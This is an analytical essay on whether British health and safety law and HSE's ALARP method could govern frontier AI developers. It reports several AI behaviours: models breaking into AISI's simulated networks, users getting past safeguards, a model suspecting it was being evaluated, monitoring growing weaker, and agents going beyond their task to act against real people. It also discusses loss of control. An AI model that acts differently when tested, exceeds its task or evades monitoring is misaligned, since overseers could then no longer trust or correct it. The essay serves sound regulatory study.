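HSE's policy on further measures matters to an AI developer only if the law covers what the developer does and the technology has the features that make good practice insufficient. These conditions are separate, because the law could cover a developer whose product is well understood, and a technology could have every feature of a novel hazard while no British safety regulator has power over the company that makes it.

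### What HSE says about AI

In its 2026 statement on AI, HSE describes three roles. It regulates AI that affects health and safety in the workplaces it is responsible for, and AI in the design, manufacture and supply of machinery and equipment for use at work. The third role is vaguer and covers AI that affects HSE's job of protecting "people and places". In a summary of an earlier version of HSE's approach, Burges Salmon took this to include building safety, chemicals and pesticides, which HSE already regulated.

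Employers must assess the risk from any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, and must reduce that risk to ALARP. They should also deal with cyber security threats. HSE considers the 1974 Act suitable because the goals it sets apply to any technology. Minutes of a January board meeting (HSE, 2026) record that inspectors look out for AI, but that duty holders, as usual, must identify and manage its risks.

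HSE regards the novelty as temporary. It hopes to reach a point, as benchmarks develop, where AI risk "is no longer novel" and firms manage it like any other risk. This implies that the risk is still novel today, though HSE does not go on to ask employers for more than good practice. HSE Network's *A look at the HSE’s regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) takes the statement to mean that AI is not an exceptional category of risk. HSE could still demand further measures on that reading, because the ordinary law already requires more where standards are missing.

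The statement does not mention frontier models, and HSE does not appear to have classed one as a major hazard in any published document. HSE plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety regulation applies to AI.

### Could section 3 cover the release of a model?

Of the existing duties, the section 3 duty to people outside a firm comes closest to covering a developer. The courts have read it broadly. In *R v Associated Octel* (1996), the House of Lords upheld a chemical company's conviction after a fire at its site burned a contractor's employee who was repairing a tank. The Lords treated the scope of a company's undertaking as a question of fact. Section 3 can also apply where no dangerous plant is involved. In 2007 a jury convicted the Metropolitan Police under it over the operation in which officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, whom they had mistaken for a suicide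 bomber.

Training and supplying models is a frontier developer's main business. If the developer runs a model on its own computers and sells access to the public, a court could easily treat this as part of its undertaking. The argument is harder if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), because other people can then run the model and remove its safeguards, although the developer still chose to publish the weights.

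A prosecutor would also have to show a risk to health or safety, because Section 3 covers no other kind. It does not apply to a model that discriminates against some job applicants or helps criminals empty bank accounts, though it might apply to one that helps them disable a hospital's computers. Many of the feared harms also depend on a user deliberately misusing the model, and no court appears to have decided whether a developer exposes the public to a risk by supplying a tool that criminals might use.

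Section 3 also requires the risk to be real, as opposed to fanciful or hypothetical. The Court of Appeal applied this test in *R v Porter* (2008), when it quashed a headmaster's conviction after a three-year-old pupil had jumped from playground steps, injured his head and later died. The test in HSE's precautionary policy is easier to meet, because HSE accepts a plausible explanation of how serious harm could occur. In a prosecution, the Crown would have to prove that a model created a real risk before the developer had to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

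Location also limits HSE's role, because the 1974 Act applies mainly within Great Britain and most leading developers are based in the United States. An American company that trains and runs a model outside Britain, and lets British users reach it over the internet, may not be conducting the relevant part of its business in Britain. Even if a developer works from a London office, HSE would not usually inspect it, because local authorities enforce the Act in most offices.

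Section 6 of the Act also requires those who design, make, import or supply articles for use at work to make them safe so far as is reasonably practicable. The Act defines these articles as plant, which includes machinery, equipment and appliances. A warehouse robot controlled by a model is clearly such an article. A model that an office worker uses through a website is harder to fit within that definition, and a member of the public who uses it at home is not at work.

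The existing duties could therefore cover some releases of frontier models, but no court has confirmed this, and HSE has not claimed it.

### Why COMAH does not apply

The major hazard regime is easier to rule out, because COMAH applies only to sites that hold at least a set quantity of dangerous substances. For chlorine, the lower tier starts at 10 tonnes and the upper tier at 25. An AI model is not a dangerous substance. A data centre that kept 2,500 tonnes of diesel for its emergency generators would be a COMAH site, but its safety duties under the regulations would concern the diesel rather than the AI models it ran.

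The regime does cover AI that an operator uses to run a hazardous plant, since the operator's duty is the same whatever system controls the plant. HSE is studying this use. With support from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, it has examined how AI interacts with process safety at major accident sites. Another project, ThinkSHARP, concerns "cognitive offloading", in which people let a machine do their thinking. HSE's *Health and safety updates* (2026) invited engineers in critical infrastructure and the process industries to say how AI influences their safety decisions.

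Some operators already use AI to help control plant. Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, collected 247 examples from 14 sectors, mostly through an anonymous survey in 2024. About 21% involved controlling plant or equipment. In some process plants, AI set fill limits for vessels and monitored them for excess pressure. After Buncefield, regulators demanded separate, tested equipment for this kind of job. The survey relied on volunteers, many of whom HSE found through LinkedIn, so it shows that these uses exist but not how common they are.

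All this research is about what happens when an operator brings AI into a dangerous plant, not whether the model itself could be the hazard.

### Is the technology new?

HSE's approach can be used to test whether frontier AI needs more than good practice, even outside HSE's legal remit. The criteria, drawn from HSE's conditions for precaution and the offshore industry's description of its most uncertain decisions, are whether the technology is new, whether anyone can assess it reliably, whether experts agree, whether good practice covers the whole activity, whether many people could die, and whether there is good reason to think they could.

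Whether frontier AI meets the first criterion depends on how it is used. In the survey by Chambers and colleagues, the most common specific use was generating health and safety documents, which made up about a quarter of the examples. A site manager who asks a chatbot to draft a risk assessment is not operating a prototype, although the draft may be bad.

The newest models, however, have abilities that earlier ones lacked. AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks for a model to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's range simulating a small, weakly defended company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models have since broken into its hardest range, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6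 Sol, failed every attempt at that range.

The evaluation organisation METR finds the same speed of improvement on other tasks. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. At that rate, it grows about threefold in six months and tenfold in a year.

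This makes it hard to treat a new model as a repeat of the last one. A developer cannot assume that a new model is unable to do something just because its predecessor failed at it, whereas an operator that replaces a pressure vessel with another of the same design can rely on the first one's record. Frontier AI therefore meets this criterion again with each large gain in ability, even though people have used language models for years.

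### Can anyone assess the danger reliably?

AISI's hardest range shows how quickly a test can stop being informative. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports. The results were:

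| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The times and costs still show that the newer model is faster and cheaper. But when a model passes a test every time, the test cannot show how much harder a network the model could break into.

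METR has had similar trouble. In March, METR (2026) reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to the analyst's choices as models completed more of its tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake cut its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on those for older models. METR has since added much longer tasks, and public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Even so, Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

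An error of 20% would not worry HSE much, since it accepts that accident frequencies may be wrong by a factor of ten. A more serious problem is that these tests do not measure risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with a US aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. A threshold can show that a model is able to help with an attack, but not how many people would try, how often they would succeed or how many people they would hurt.

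Tests can also understate what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues point out that evaluators may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will. Slightly rewording a question can change the result. Evaluators also struggle to reproduce real tasks, in which goals are vague and several AI systems may interact.

Developers cannot compensate by relying on close supervision in use. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many methods of monitoring AI systems are new and that "their efficacy and limits are poorly understood". *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that make monitoring possible and found that many were weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will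 always behave as intended.

In one of AISI's alignment tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a good result may be weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Engineers do not have this problem with a relief valve, which works the same way on a test bench as on a reactor.

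Frontier AI meets this criterion more clearly than it meets any of the others. The evidence comes from the organisations that run the tests, and they have no obvious reason to exaggerate how poorly their methods work.

### Do experts agree?

Ziosi and colleagues find a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus", which they attribute to the rapid pace of change. Experts have not agreed on basic questions such as how to describe a safeguard's effectiveness, how to keep a test valid as models improve, or how to build a risk model that covers enough of the ways harm could occur.

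They can also disagree about whether a model meets a threshold that its developer has already defined. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. A model meets it if capabilities are advancing, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason. In a document for investors, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues from the public evidence that Anthropic has probably met it already.

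Cotra works at METR, which had investigated the question with unusual access to Anthropic, but she did not take part or see the unredacted report. More data might not have settled the matter. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside experts cannot check either view properly.

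Faster research would affect safety indirectly, by leaving less time to test each model and develop safeguards before the next one.

Experts agree more about hacking. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", the company's threshold for the most serious cyber capability. Expert disagreement is therefore much less of a reason for precaution about hacking than about some other AI hazards.

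### Does good practice cover the whole activity?

Good practice exists for parts of a developer's work, such as controlling access to its computers, fixing software flaws and protecting the electrical supply to a data centre. Following it does not establish whether a model is safe to release.

General AI standards do not fill the gap. Some respondents to HSE's industry survey said they followed ISO/IEC 23894, a 2023 international standard on managing AI risk. Ziosi and colleagues say that this standard mainly addresses narrow systems, which do one kind of task, and that standards bodies largely developed it before general-purpose AI emerged. It is therefore probably suited to an employer's camera system for spotting missing hard hats, but a developer who applies it to a frontier model is using it outside its main scope.

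The developers' own safety frameworks come closer. Many concentrate on the same dangers, such as help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and many rely on capability thresholds. But companies respond differently when a model reaches one. Some say they will stop development or withhold the model, while others add a prescribed set of safeguards and continue. The frameworks often leave out a safety margin for errors in the tests.

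Ziosi and colleagues call the evidence of how well safeguards work "severely limited", because many controls are recent and some have no sustained record in real use. For example, developers can train a model to suppress dangerous knowledge, but determined users can often recover it. In a public competition in 2025, participants made more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of models then in use.

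HSE has not recognised any standard for frontier models. A few companies have voluntarily adopted frameworks, but HSE would probably not accept these as good practice in their present form. They look more like best practice, and even best practice may be inadequate here because nobody has shown how far it reduces the risk.

### Could many people die, and is there good reason to think so?

People fear that somebody will use a frontier AI model to attack essential services or make a weapon, or that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, will do serious damage that nobody intended. These harms would occur outside the developer's offices, and nothing that happens inside those offices is likely to harm many people at once.

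A cyberattack can turn a familiar hazard into a major accident. If an attacker disabled the alarms and opened the valves at the chemical works in the earlier example, the same gas could kill the same 30 people. The models AISI tested broke into a simulated company network. AISI did not test an attack on a plant like this one, and an attacker who controls office computers does not necessarily control a reactor.

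The conditions of the test also favoured the models. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody defended the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. In HSE's terms, the result is evidence about the hazard more than the risk. It shows what the models can do if the precautions fail, much as a calculation of how far chlorine from a full tank could spread ignores the chance of a leak. HSE still accepts this kind of evidence as good reason for concern.

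For biological and chemical weapons, the worst case is larger and the evidence less direct. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, by a panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. A novice would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and researchers find it hard to judge how much these barriers limit the danger. Even so, the route to harm is easy to describe, and people have already killed with both kinds of weapon.

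Agents have also caused trouble outside the laboratory. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which agents had the internet access a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI says this was one of several such incidents across the sector. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests.

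The incident shows that an agent can act against real people without its operator intending it, even when the operator specialises in AI safety. On the Regulatory Policy Committee's ranking, this is better evidence than theory alone. It does not show that an ordinary agent would harm people, because AISI's agents already had hacking tools and a hacking task, and AISI does not report any physical injury.

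### The case that frontier AI is less novel than it looks

Software security has decades of established practice, and fixing flaws, restricting access and watching for intruders may work much the same against an AI-assisted break-in as against any other. By this argument, a more capable attacker increases a known risk rather than creating a new one. That is convincing for a small firm that has neglected its updates, but less so for Zero Energy, which followed many recommended defensive practices, although it had no active defenders. If a model can beat defences that specialists considered strong, those defences may no longer be good practice, as happened with overfill protection at petrol depots after Buncefield.

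The frameworks could also mature. Ziosi and colleagues say that many of the open problems they list are visible only because the field has made substantial progress. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to use safety margins, bring in outside assessors under certain conditions, and monitor their models after release. Under HSE's method, a document like this could become good practice if British regulators adopt it and evidence shows that it works. AISI has published the changes it made after its incident so that others who run similar tests can learn from them.

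Maturity may be harder to achieve in AI than in fuel storage, where the tanks changed little during the four years it took to write the joint standards. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months for four years, it would grow about 10,000-fold. The trend may not last that long, but even a standard that took one year to agree might describe models that developers had already replaced.

Models are also still weak at some tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress is fastest where a computer can check the answer, which is a reason to doubt predictions that rely on models having good judgement in every field. This pattern is less reassuring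 about hacking, because a model can easily check whether it has got in.

The last objection is that the most extreme outcomes people fear, such as an AI system permanently escaping human control and killing a large part of humanity, are the kind of hypothetical hazard that the offshore industry's guidance excludes. Ziosi and colleagues accept that there are no relevant historical data on loss of control, and the International AI Safety Report describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely it is.

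### The verdict for each hazard

"Frontier AI" is too broad a label for a single answer. The same model may write a risk assessment in the morning and help somebody attack a network in the afternoon. HSE's criteria give different results for these uses, and the legal position varies too:

| Hazard | Which features it has | Who has a duty under existing law | Novel in HSE's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
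| Errors in AI-written safety documents or camera monitoring | Familiar uses; competent staff can check the results | The employer | Mostly no |
| AI that controls a process at a major hazard site | A known hazard with a new kind of control; many people could die | The site operator, including under COMAH | Yes |
| Poor security in a developer's ordinary computer systems | Well-understood flaws and established practice | The developer, if health or safety is at risk | No, unless a stolen model would create one of the hazards below |
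| Models that can break into well-defended networks | New ability; tests that models have outgrown; strong evidence | Perhaps the developer, under section 3 | Yes |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | A clear route to mass harm; very uncertain likelihood | Perhaps the developer, under section 3 | Yes |
| Agents that act outside their instructions | Real incidents; unproven monitoring | The employer that uses them at work; perhaps the developer | Yes |
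| Permanent loss of human control | A causal theory; no direct record; experts divided | Doubtful | Borderline |
| Harm to distressed users of chatbots | Evidence of harm to individuals; effects that build up over months | Perhaps the developer, under section 3 | Partly, but not a major hazard |

HSE's authority is clearest for AI that controls a dangerous plant. The plant's operator can still use much of what it already knows, such as how to keep a separate, conventional safety system that shuts the process down whatever the AI does. Some firms in the survey by Chambers and colleagues reported having such a backup. With one, the operator may be able to prevent the AI from causing the worst accident, even though the AI is novel.

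The hacking case meets every criterion except, perhaps, disagreement among experts. It does not need to meet that one, because if experts agree that a model is dangerous, there is more reason for precautions than if they were unsure. The main uncertainties are how often attackers would get past a developer's safeguards and whether they could then cause physical harm.

With biological and chemical weapons, the case for precaution depends more on the size of the possible harm. Developers cannot rule out the danger and there is a known route to harm, which together meet HSE's first condition. The second is also met, because no one can estimate the likelihood well enough to complete a normal risk assessment. A critic can reasonably argue that a particular model adds little to what a determined person could find elsewhere. That argument is about how much precaution the model needs, and the developer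 is best placed to produce the evidence.

Harm to individual users seems more like an occupational disease than a chemical explosion, because it can build up gradually. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after ChatGPT had given him harmful advice over several months. They note that developers often test short conversations, which can miss this kind of danger. One death shows that such harm is possible, but not how common it is. Existing practice in mental health care could guide part of the response, but it was not designed for a product that talks to people for months without a clinician.

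Permanent loss of control is the borderline case. There is evidence for some of the early steps. Agents sometimes act in ways their operators did not intend, monitoring is getting harder, and developers cannot guarantee good behaviour. The later steps, in which a system resists every attempt to stop it and acquires the means to kill large numbers of people, are supported only by argument. HSE accepts a sound theoretical explanation under its policy, so the absence of a past disaster does not rule this hazard out. But an explanation in which each step is uncertain justifies less drastic precautions than a demonstrated ability does, and a British court that required proof of a real risk might not accept it.

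## What would HSE's method ask of a frontier AI developer, and where does it fail?

Help with serious cyberattacks is the AI hazard with the strongest evidence, so it is a fair test of HSE's method. Suppose that a developer is about to release a model that can break into well-defended networks, and that a court would apply section 3 of the 1974 Act to the release. The developer can then use HSE's five steps to work out what it must do beyond good practice.

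### The scenario and the existing practice

In the main scenario, a criminal group pays for access to the model, gets round its safeguards and uses it to shut down several hospitals' computers. Patients die because staff cannot see test results and have to turn ambulances away. The developer may leave out attacks that only steal money, since the Act covers health and safety. But it has to include other routes to the same harm. For example, somebody could steal the model, or download it if the developer publishes its weights, and then remove the safeguards.

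It is hard to list the ways a model could be misused. Ziosi and colleagues call the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose abilities depend on the prompts, tools and other software that people combine with them. They add that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. A developer without such a list would fail HSE's first step even if its model had done well in every test.

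Under the second and third steps, the developer must follow recognised practice for securing its own computers, including those that hold the weights. That practice does not settle who should be able to use the model, or for what, so the developer must also look for further measures.

### The measures a developer could take

HSE advises designers to consider the safest practicable option first, and for an AI model some of the safest options come before training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed so far for concentrating on the decision to release. It says that an aerospace system is safe because engineers reduced the danger throughout its development, not because it passed tests without crashing. HSE similarly says that frequent inspection of a critical part makes its failure rate less uncertain, but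 doesn't make the part less likely to fail unless somebody repairs it. Testing a model for hacking ability likewise gives the developer evidence, but is not a safeguard.

A developer could reduce the hazard at its source by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. Suppose this lowers the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%, and that the developer's previous model scored 30%.

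The size of that improvement depends on the starting point. The removal cuts the score by 10 percentage points compared with an unfiltered version of the same model, but the new model still scores 50 points more than the previous one. HSE normally compares a measure with the present situation, but for something new it starts from an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice. No such option exists for releasing a frontier model, so a developer could choose whichever comparison suits it.

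Neither comparison measures risk. If a serious attack depends on the tasks that the model can no longer do, the risk may have fallen by much more than a tenth. If attackers can try again, it may have fallen by less. For example, if each score were the chance of success in a single attempt, and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in two attempts would be 99% without the removal and 96% with it. The scores also don't measure how many criminals would try, how well hospitals defend themselves or how many patients would die.

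The case for the measure is that it affects every route in the scenario, because a thief cannot switch off a model's lack of knowledge. But if the developer publishes the weights, users can try to train the knowledge back in.

A developer can also limit who uses its model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Restricted access keeps a model from most criminals and gives defenders time to prepare. The model remains as capable as before, so the benefit of restricting access depends on what the defenders fix in that time and how well they protect their own access.

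The cost of waiting is hard to measure. In its rule on postponed production, HSE assumes that a firm can sell the same product later, as an oil company can. But an AI model loses value during a delay because rivals catch up, so its developer could argue that waiting costs it much more than it would cost such a firm.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches another possible measure, in which an AI assistant monitors how people use the model and reports suspected violations to staff. This works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers.

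HSE expects the combination of measures that leaves the lowest risk, so a developer that had restricted access to its model would still need a reason for leaving cyberattack material in the training data. It might reply that defenders need a model that understands attacks. HSE would let the developer subtract the risk added by weakening defenders from the benefit of removing the material, because both concern the same hazard.

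### Can the developer refuse a measure because of its cost?

Suppose that restricting access would cost the developer £23m a year and would prevent every attack in the scenario. The developer estimates the harm from three figures, each of which could be wrong by a factor of ten. All the inputs here are invented, except HSE's current value for a death:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
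| Serious attempts on British hospitals each year | 10 | 100 |
| Share that succeed only because of the model | 1% | 10% |
| Deaths per successful attack | 1 | 10 |
| Deaths prevented each year | 0.1 | 100 |
| Value at £2,264,000 per death | £226,400 | £226.4m |
| Proportion factor | About 100 | About 0.1 |

The expected harm is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, and so is the proportion factor. At the low estimate of harm, the developer could refuse the measure under any of HSE's published values. At the high estimate, the measure would pass even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The geometric mean of the two estimates gives a proportion factor of about 3, so the developer could refuse the measure if the limit were 2 but not if it were 10. Nuclear inspectors have used both limits for risks to the public.

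The developer therefore cannot rule the measure out on cost. HSE's withdrawn general circular told inspectors to apply the precautionary principle in this situation, and restricted access looks reasonable because another developer has already done it, so the developer would have to adopt it. The developer might argue that its case does not meet the stricter condition for precaution in HSE's book, but it would have to explain why it trusted one column of the table more than the other.

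A more expensive measure would be harder to judge. If the developer had to spend up to ten times the benefit, its limit would be £2.3bn a year at the high estimate and £2.3m at the low one. HSE's method calls for caution, but whether the developer must pay for a measure that costs between those amounts depends on which estimate it uses.

### Who has proposed ALARP for frontier AI?

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) listed ALARP as one of several tests of acceptable risk, along with using the best available technology and obtaining the consent of the people affected. They argued instead for risk thresholds, which are fixed limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. A threshold might, for example, limit how much a model may increase the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

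Nobody could estimate such risks reliably, so Koessler and colleagues advised companies to base decisions mainly on capability thresholds and to use risk thresholds to help set them. They also warned that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. ALARP has the same weakness, because a low estimate of the risk also makes safeguards look too expensive.

HSE uses thresholds to mark the region in which the ALARP duty applies in full, so the two are not alternatives. Its limits can therefore be compared with one that Buhl and colleagues used as an illustration. Under that limit, a model is unacceptable if its chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million a year or more.

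HSE's limit for a single industrial site, extended to 1,000 deaths by the method in its now-withdrawn COMAH circular, is 1 in 100,000 a year. The circular placed the boundary of broadly acceptable societal risk about 100 times lower, at roughly 1 in 10 million a year. The illustrative AI limit therefore forbids a risk that HSE's inspectors might have accepted at a site that followed good practice, without asking for further measures. Under a limit that strict, ALARP would require little further risk reduction, but developers would have to measure a very small probability to show that they met the limit.

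Feakins and colleagues support ALARP more directly, as part of the risk assessment behind a safety case. The developer first tries to eliminate a hazard, then reduces its likelihood or severity, and records what remains. Their example is a model that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The model learns this information from training data that is too large to clean completely, so the developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests, and adds another safeguard because that training is imperfect. The "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

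In HSE's system, the duty holder makes that decision first, but an inspector can challenge it and a court can overrule it. A frontier developer that acts as its own risk owner is accepting a risk on behalf of hospital patients who have no say.

### Does ALARP solve the problem of unlimited harm?

Feakins and colleagues also use ALARP to address a problem with multiplying probability by severity. If releasing a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, they write, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They think ALARP eases this problem because a developer may release the model once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement they would bring.

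If the harm is infinite, any measure that makes it even slightly less likely has infinite value. The proportion factor, which is cost divided by benefit, is then zero whatever the measure costs. No cost could be grossly disproportionate, so the developer would have to adopt every measure that might help.

Some measures could also reduce the risk of catastrophe in one way and increase it in another. Restricting a model might make criminals less likely to cause a catastrophe, but defenders slightly more likely to fail to prevent one. Both effects would have infinite value, so the calculation could not show whether to restrict the model.

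A very large but finite value avoids this. The deaths of 8 billion people come to about £18,000 trillion at HSE's current value per death. A measure that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth £18m, and with a limit of ten times the benefit, the developer might have to spend £180m on it. For a reduction of one in a trillion, the developer could stop at £180,000. Cost can rule measures out again, but only if the developer can tell those two reductions apart, which no existing test of a model can do. The calculation also leaves out future generations.

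For extreme harm, HSE asks whether the risk is tolerable before it applies ALARP. In its book, HSE accepts that society finds some risks unacceptable because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". The COMAH circular said that the proportion factor for an intolerable risk to an individual would be "very high, or infinite", but that the test of gross disproportion does not apply to such a risk. HSE therefore dealt with a similar infinity by taking cost out of the decision.

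A weaker form of the claim by Feakins and colleagues is easier to defend. Under HSE's general circular, the search for further safety measures could end once neither the developer nor the inspector could identify another reasonable one, so a developer could finish without putting a value on extinction. But this works only if the inspector knows what else the developer could do.

### Where the comparison with industrial sites breaks down

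**A model has no site boundary.** HSE's limit for accidents that kill many people applies to a single industrial activity, such as a chemical works or a pipeline. Buhl and colleagues expect a frontier model to be used widely and for any purpose. Averaging the harm over a whole country makes the risk to each person look small. In the high estimate above, 100 deaths a year among nearly 70 million people is an annual risk of about 1 in 700,000, only just above HSE's broadly acceptable region. At the geometric mean, the risk is about 1 in 22 million, far inside that region.

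HSE has dealt with a similar problem in domestic gas. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year. That was below the line of 1 in a million, but HSE still enforced the law firmly where appropriate, because some landlords were avoiding cheap safety checks and putting their tenants at greater risk. A developer should likewise consider the people most exposed, such as intensive care patients in a poorly defended hospital, although it cannot identify them by their location as the operator of a chemical works can.

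**Other people cause the harm.** HSE expects duty holders to deal only with risks they can control or whose consequences they can mitigate. A developer controls access to its model, but not the attackers or the hospital's defences. Unlike corrosion, attackers also adapt to safeguards, so a safeguard's past failure rate is a poor guide to whether it will stop the next attack.

The developer may add that criminals blocked by a safeguard would use a rival's model. In HSE's closest example, a railway operator that raises its fares need not consider whether some passengers will switch to driving, which is more dangerous, because it cannot control that choice or work out the overall effect. The government may take the switch into account. By the same reasoning, a developer should not be able to excuse a missing safeguard by guessing which model criminals would use instead. But if the guess is right,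 the safeguard will prevent little harm. HSE's method assesses one duty holder at a time, so it does not solve a problem that depends on what all the developers do.

**The technology changes quickly.** Buhl and colleagues suggest that a safety case should allow for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and that the developer should write a new case once the model improves by more than that. COMAH operators may go five years between reviews of their safety reports. But the law can set a moving standard. HSE describes regulations on genetically modified micro-organisms that required accepted good practice "in step with evolving scientific knowledge". Biologists had agreed general principles for that work, and somebody would have to establish equivalent principles for AI and keep them up to date.

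**No regulator recognises good practice for frontier AI.** Feakins and colleagues observe that firms in other industries can derive their safety requirements from established regulations and standards, which frontier AI lacks. HSE considers an approved code of practice particularly effective where technology is developing rapidly and the industry is organised, uniform and able to regulate itself to a fair degree. The few companies that build frontier models might partly fit that description, but HSE has not claimed the role of writing such a code, and AISI is a research body. Until a regulator takes on that role, Anthropic's restricted release is at most best practice, which inspectors could not require other developers to copy.

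### Could the method ever forbid a model?

A developer could argue that building the most capable model possible is the "very essence" of its business. If HSE accepted this, it might be unable to reject the design and could only ask how to make its risks ALARP.

HSE does not cite a case for this rule, but the rule closely matches a 1996 High Court decision, *Langridge, Canterbury City Council v Howletts and Port Lympne Estates*. The Howletts zoo encouraged social contact between keepers and animals, and tigers killed a keeper at feeding time. The zoo challenged a prohibition notice, and the main issue was whether it could let an employee enter the tigers' enclosure, contrary to a code of practice. The court held that the 1974 Act governs how people do their work and cannot be used to decide what work they may do. An activity that is dangerous by ordinary standards can be legitimate if the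 task requires it.

Inspectors can still take enforcement action over how a firm carries out such work. In 2016 a court fined South Lakes Safari Zoo £297,500 for breaches of the Act, according to CMS's *Zoo fined £297,500 for safety failings*. A tiger had killed a keeper after getting through a self-locking door with a defective bolt. The zoo could lawfully keep tigers, but it had to make sure the door locked. Similarly, a developer might be free to build a capable model and still be liable for safeguards that failed in a foreseeable way.

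A developer probably could not rely on Howletts to defend an unrestricted release. HSE expects the rule to apply rarely, and Anthropic stayed in business while it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. The case also concerned the duty to employees, and a court might be less willing to accept a danger to hospital patients who have nothing to do with the developer's work.

Stopping a model before training would be harder. HSE says its inspectors may have no formal power to halt a design that is not an article for use at work, unless a specific law lets them intervene. Without that power, they would have to persuade the developer, perhaps by warning that they could take action when it released the model.

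Howletts seems to conflict with HSE's rule that a firm must reduce an unacceptable risk "almost irrespective of cost" or stop the activity. If a developer could not reduce the risk enough without giving up its business, Howletts would let it continue, but HSE's rule would require it to stop.

Past bans suggest a way to reconcile them. HSE considers a ban if no control can be relied on to work, or if nothing can allay society's concerns. Regulations in 1967 prohibited the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen very difficult to contain. Later regulations barred people under 18 from certain work with lead, mainly on ethical grounds. Both bans came from regulations, not from an inspector's reading of the general duties. An inspector could therefore use HSE's method to demand safeguards, or to stop a particular release until the developer had dealt with the risk, but a permanent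 ban on a type of model would need new law.

Such a law would have to come before the model's weights were public. HSE notes that a ban does not fully solve a hazard that is already widespread, as with asbestos, which workers have to remove before they demolish a building. Nobody can remove a model from every computer people have copied it to.
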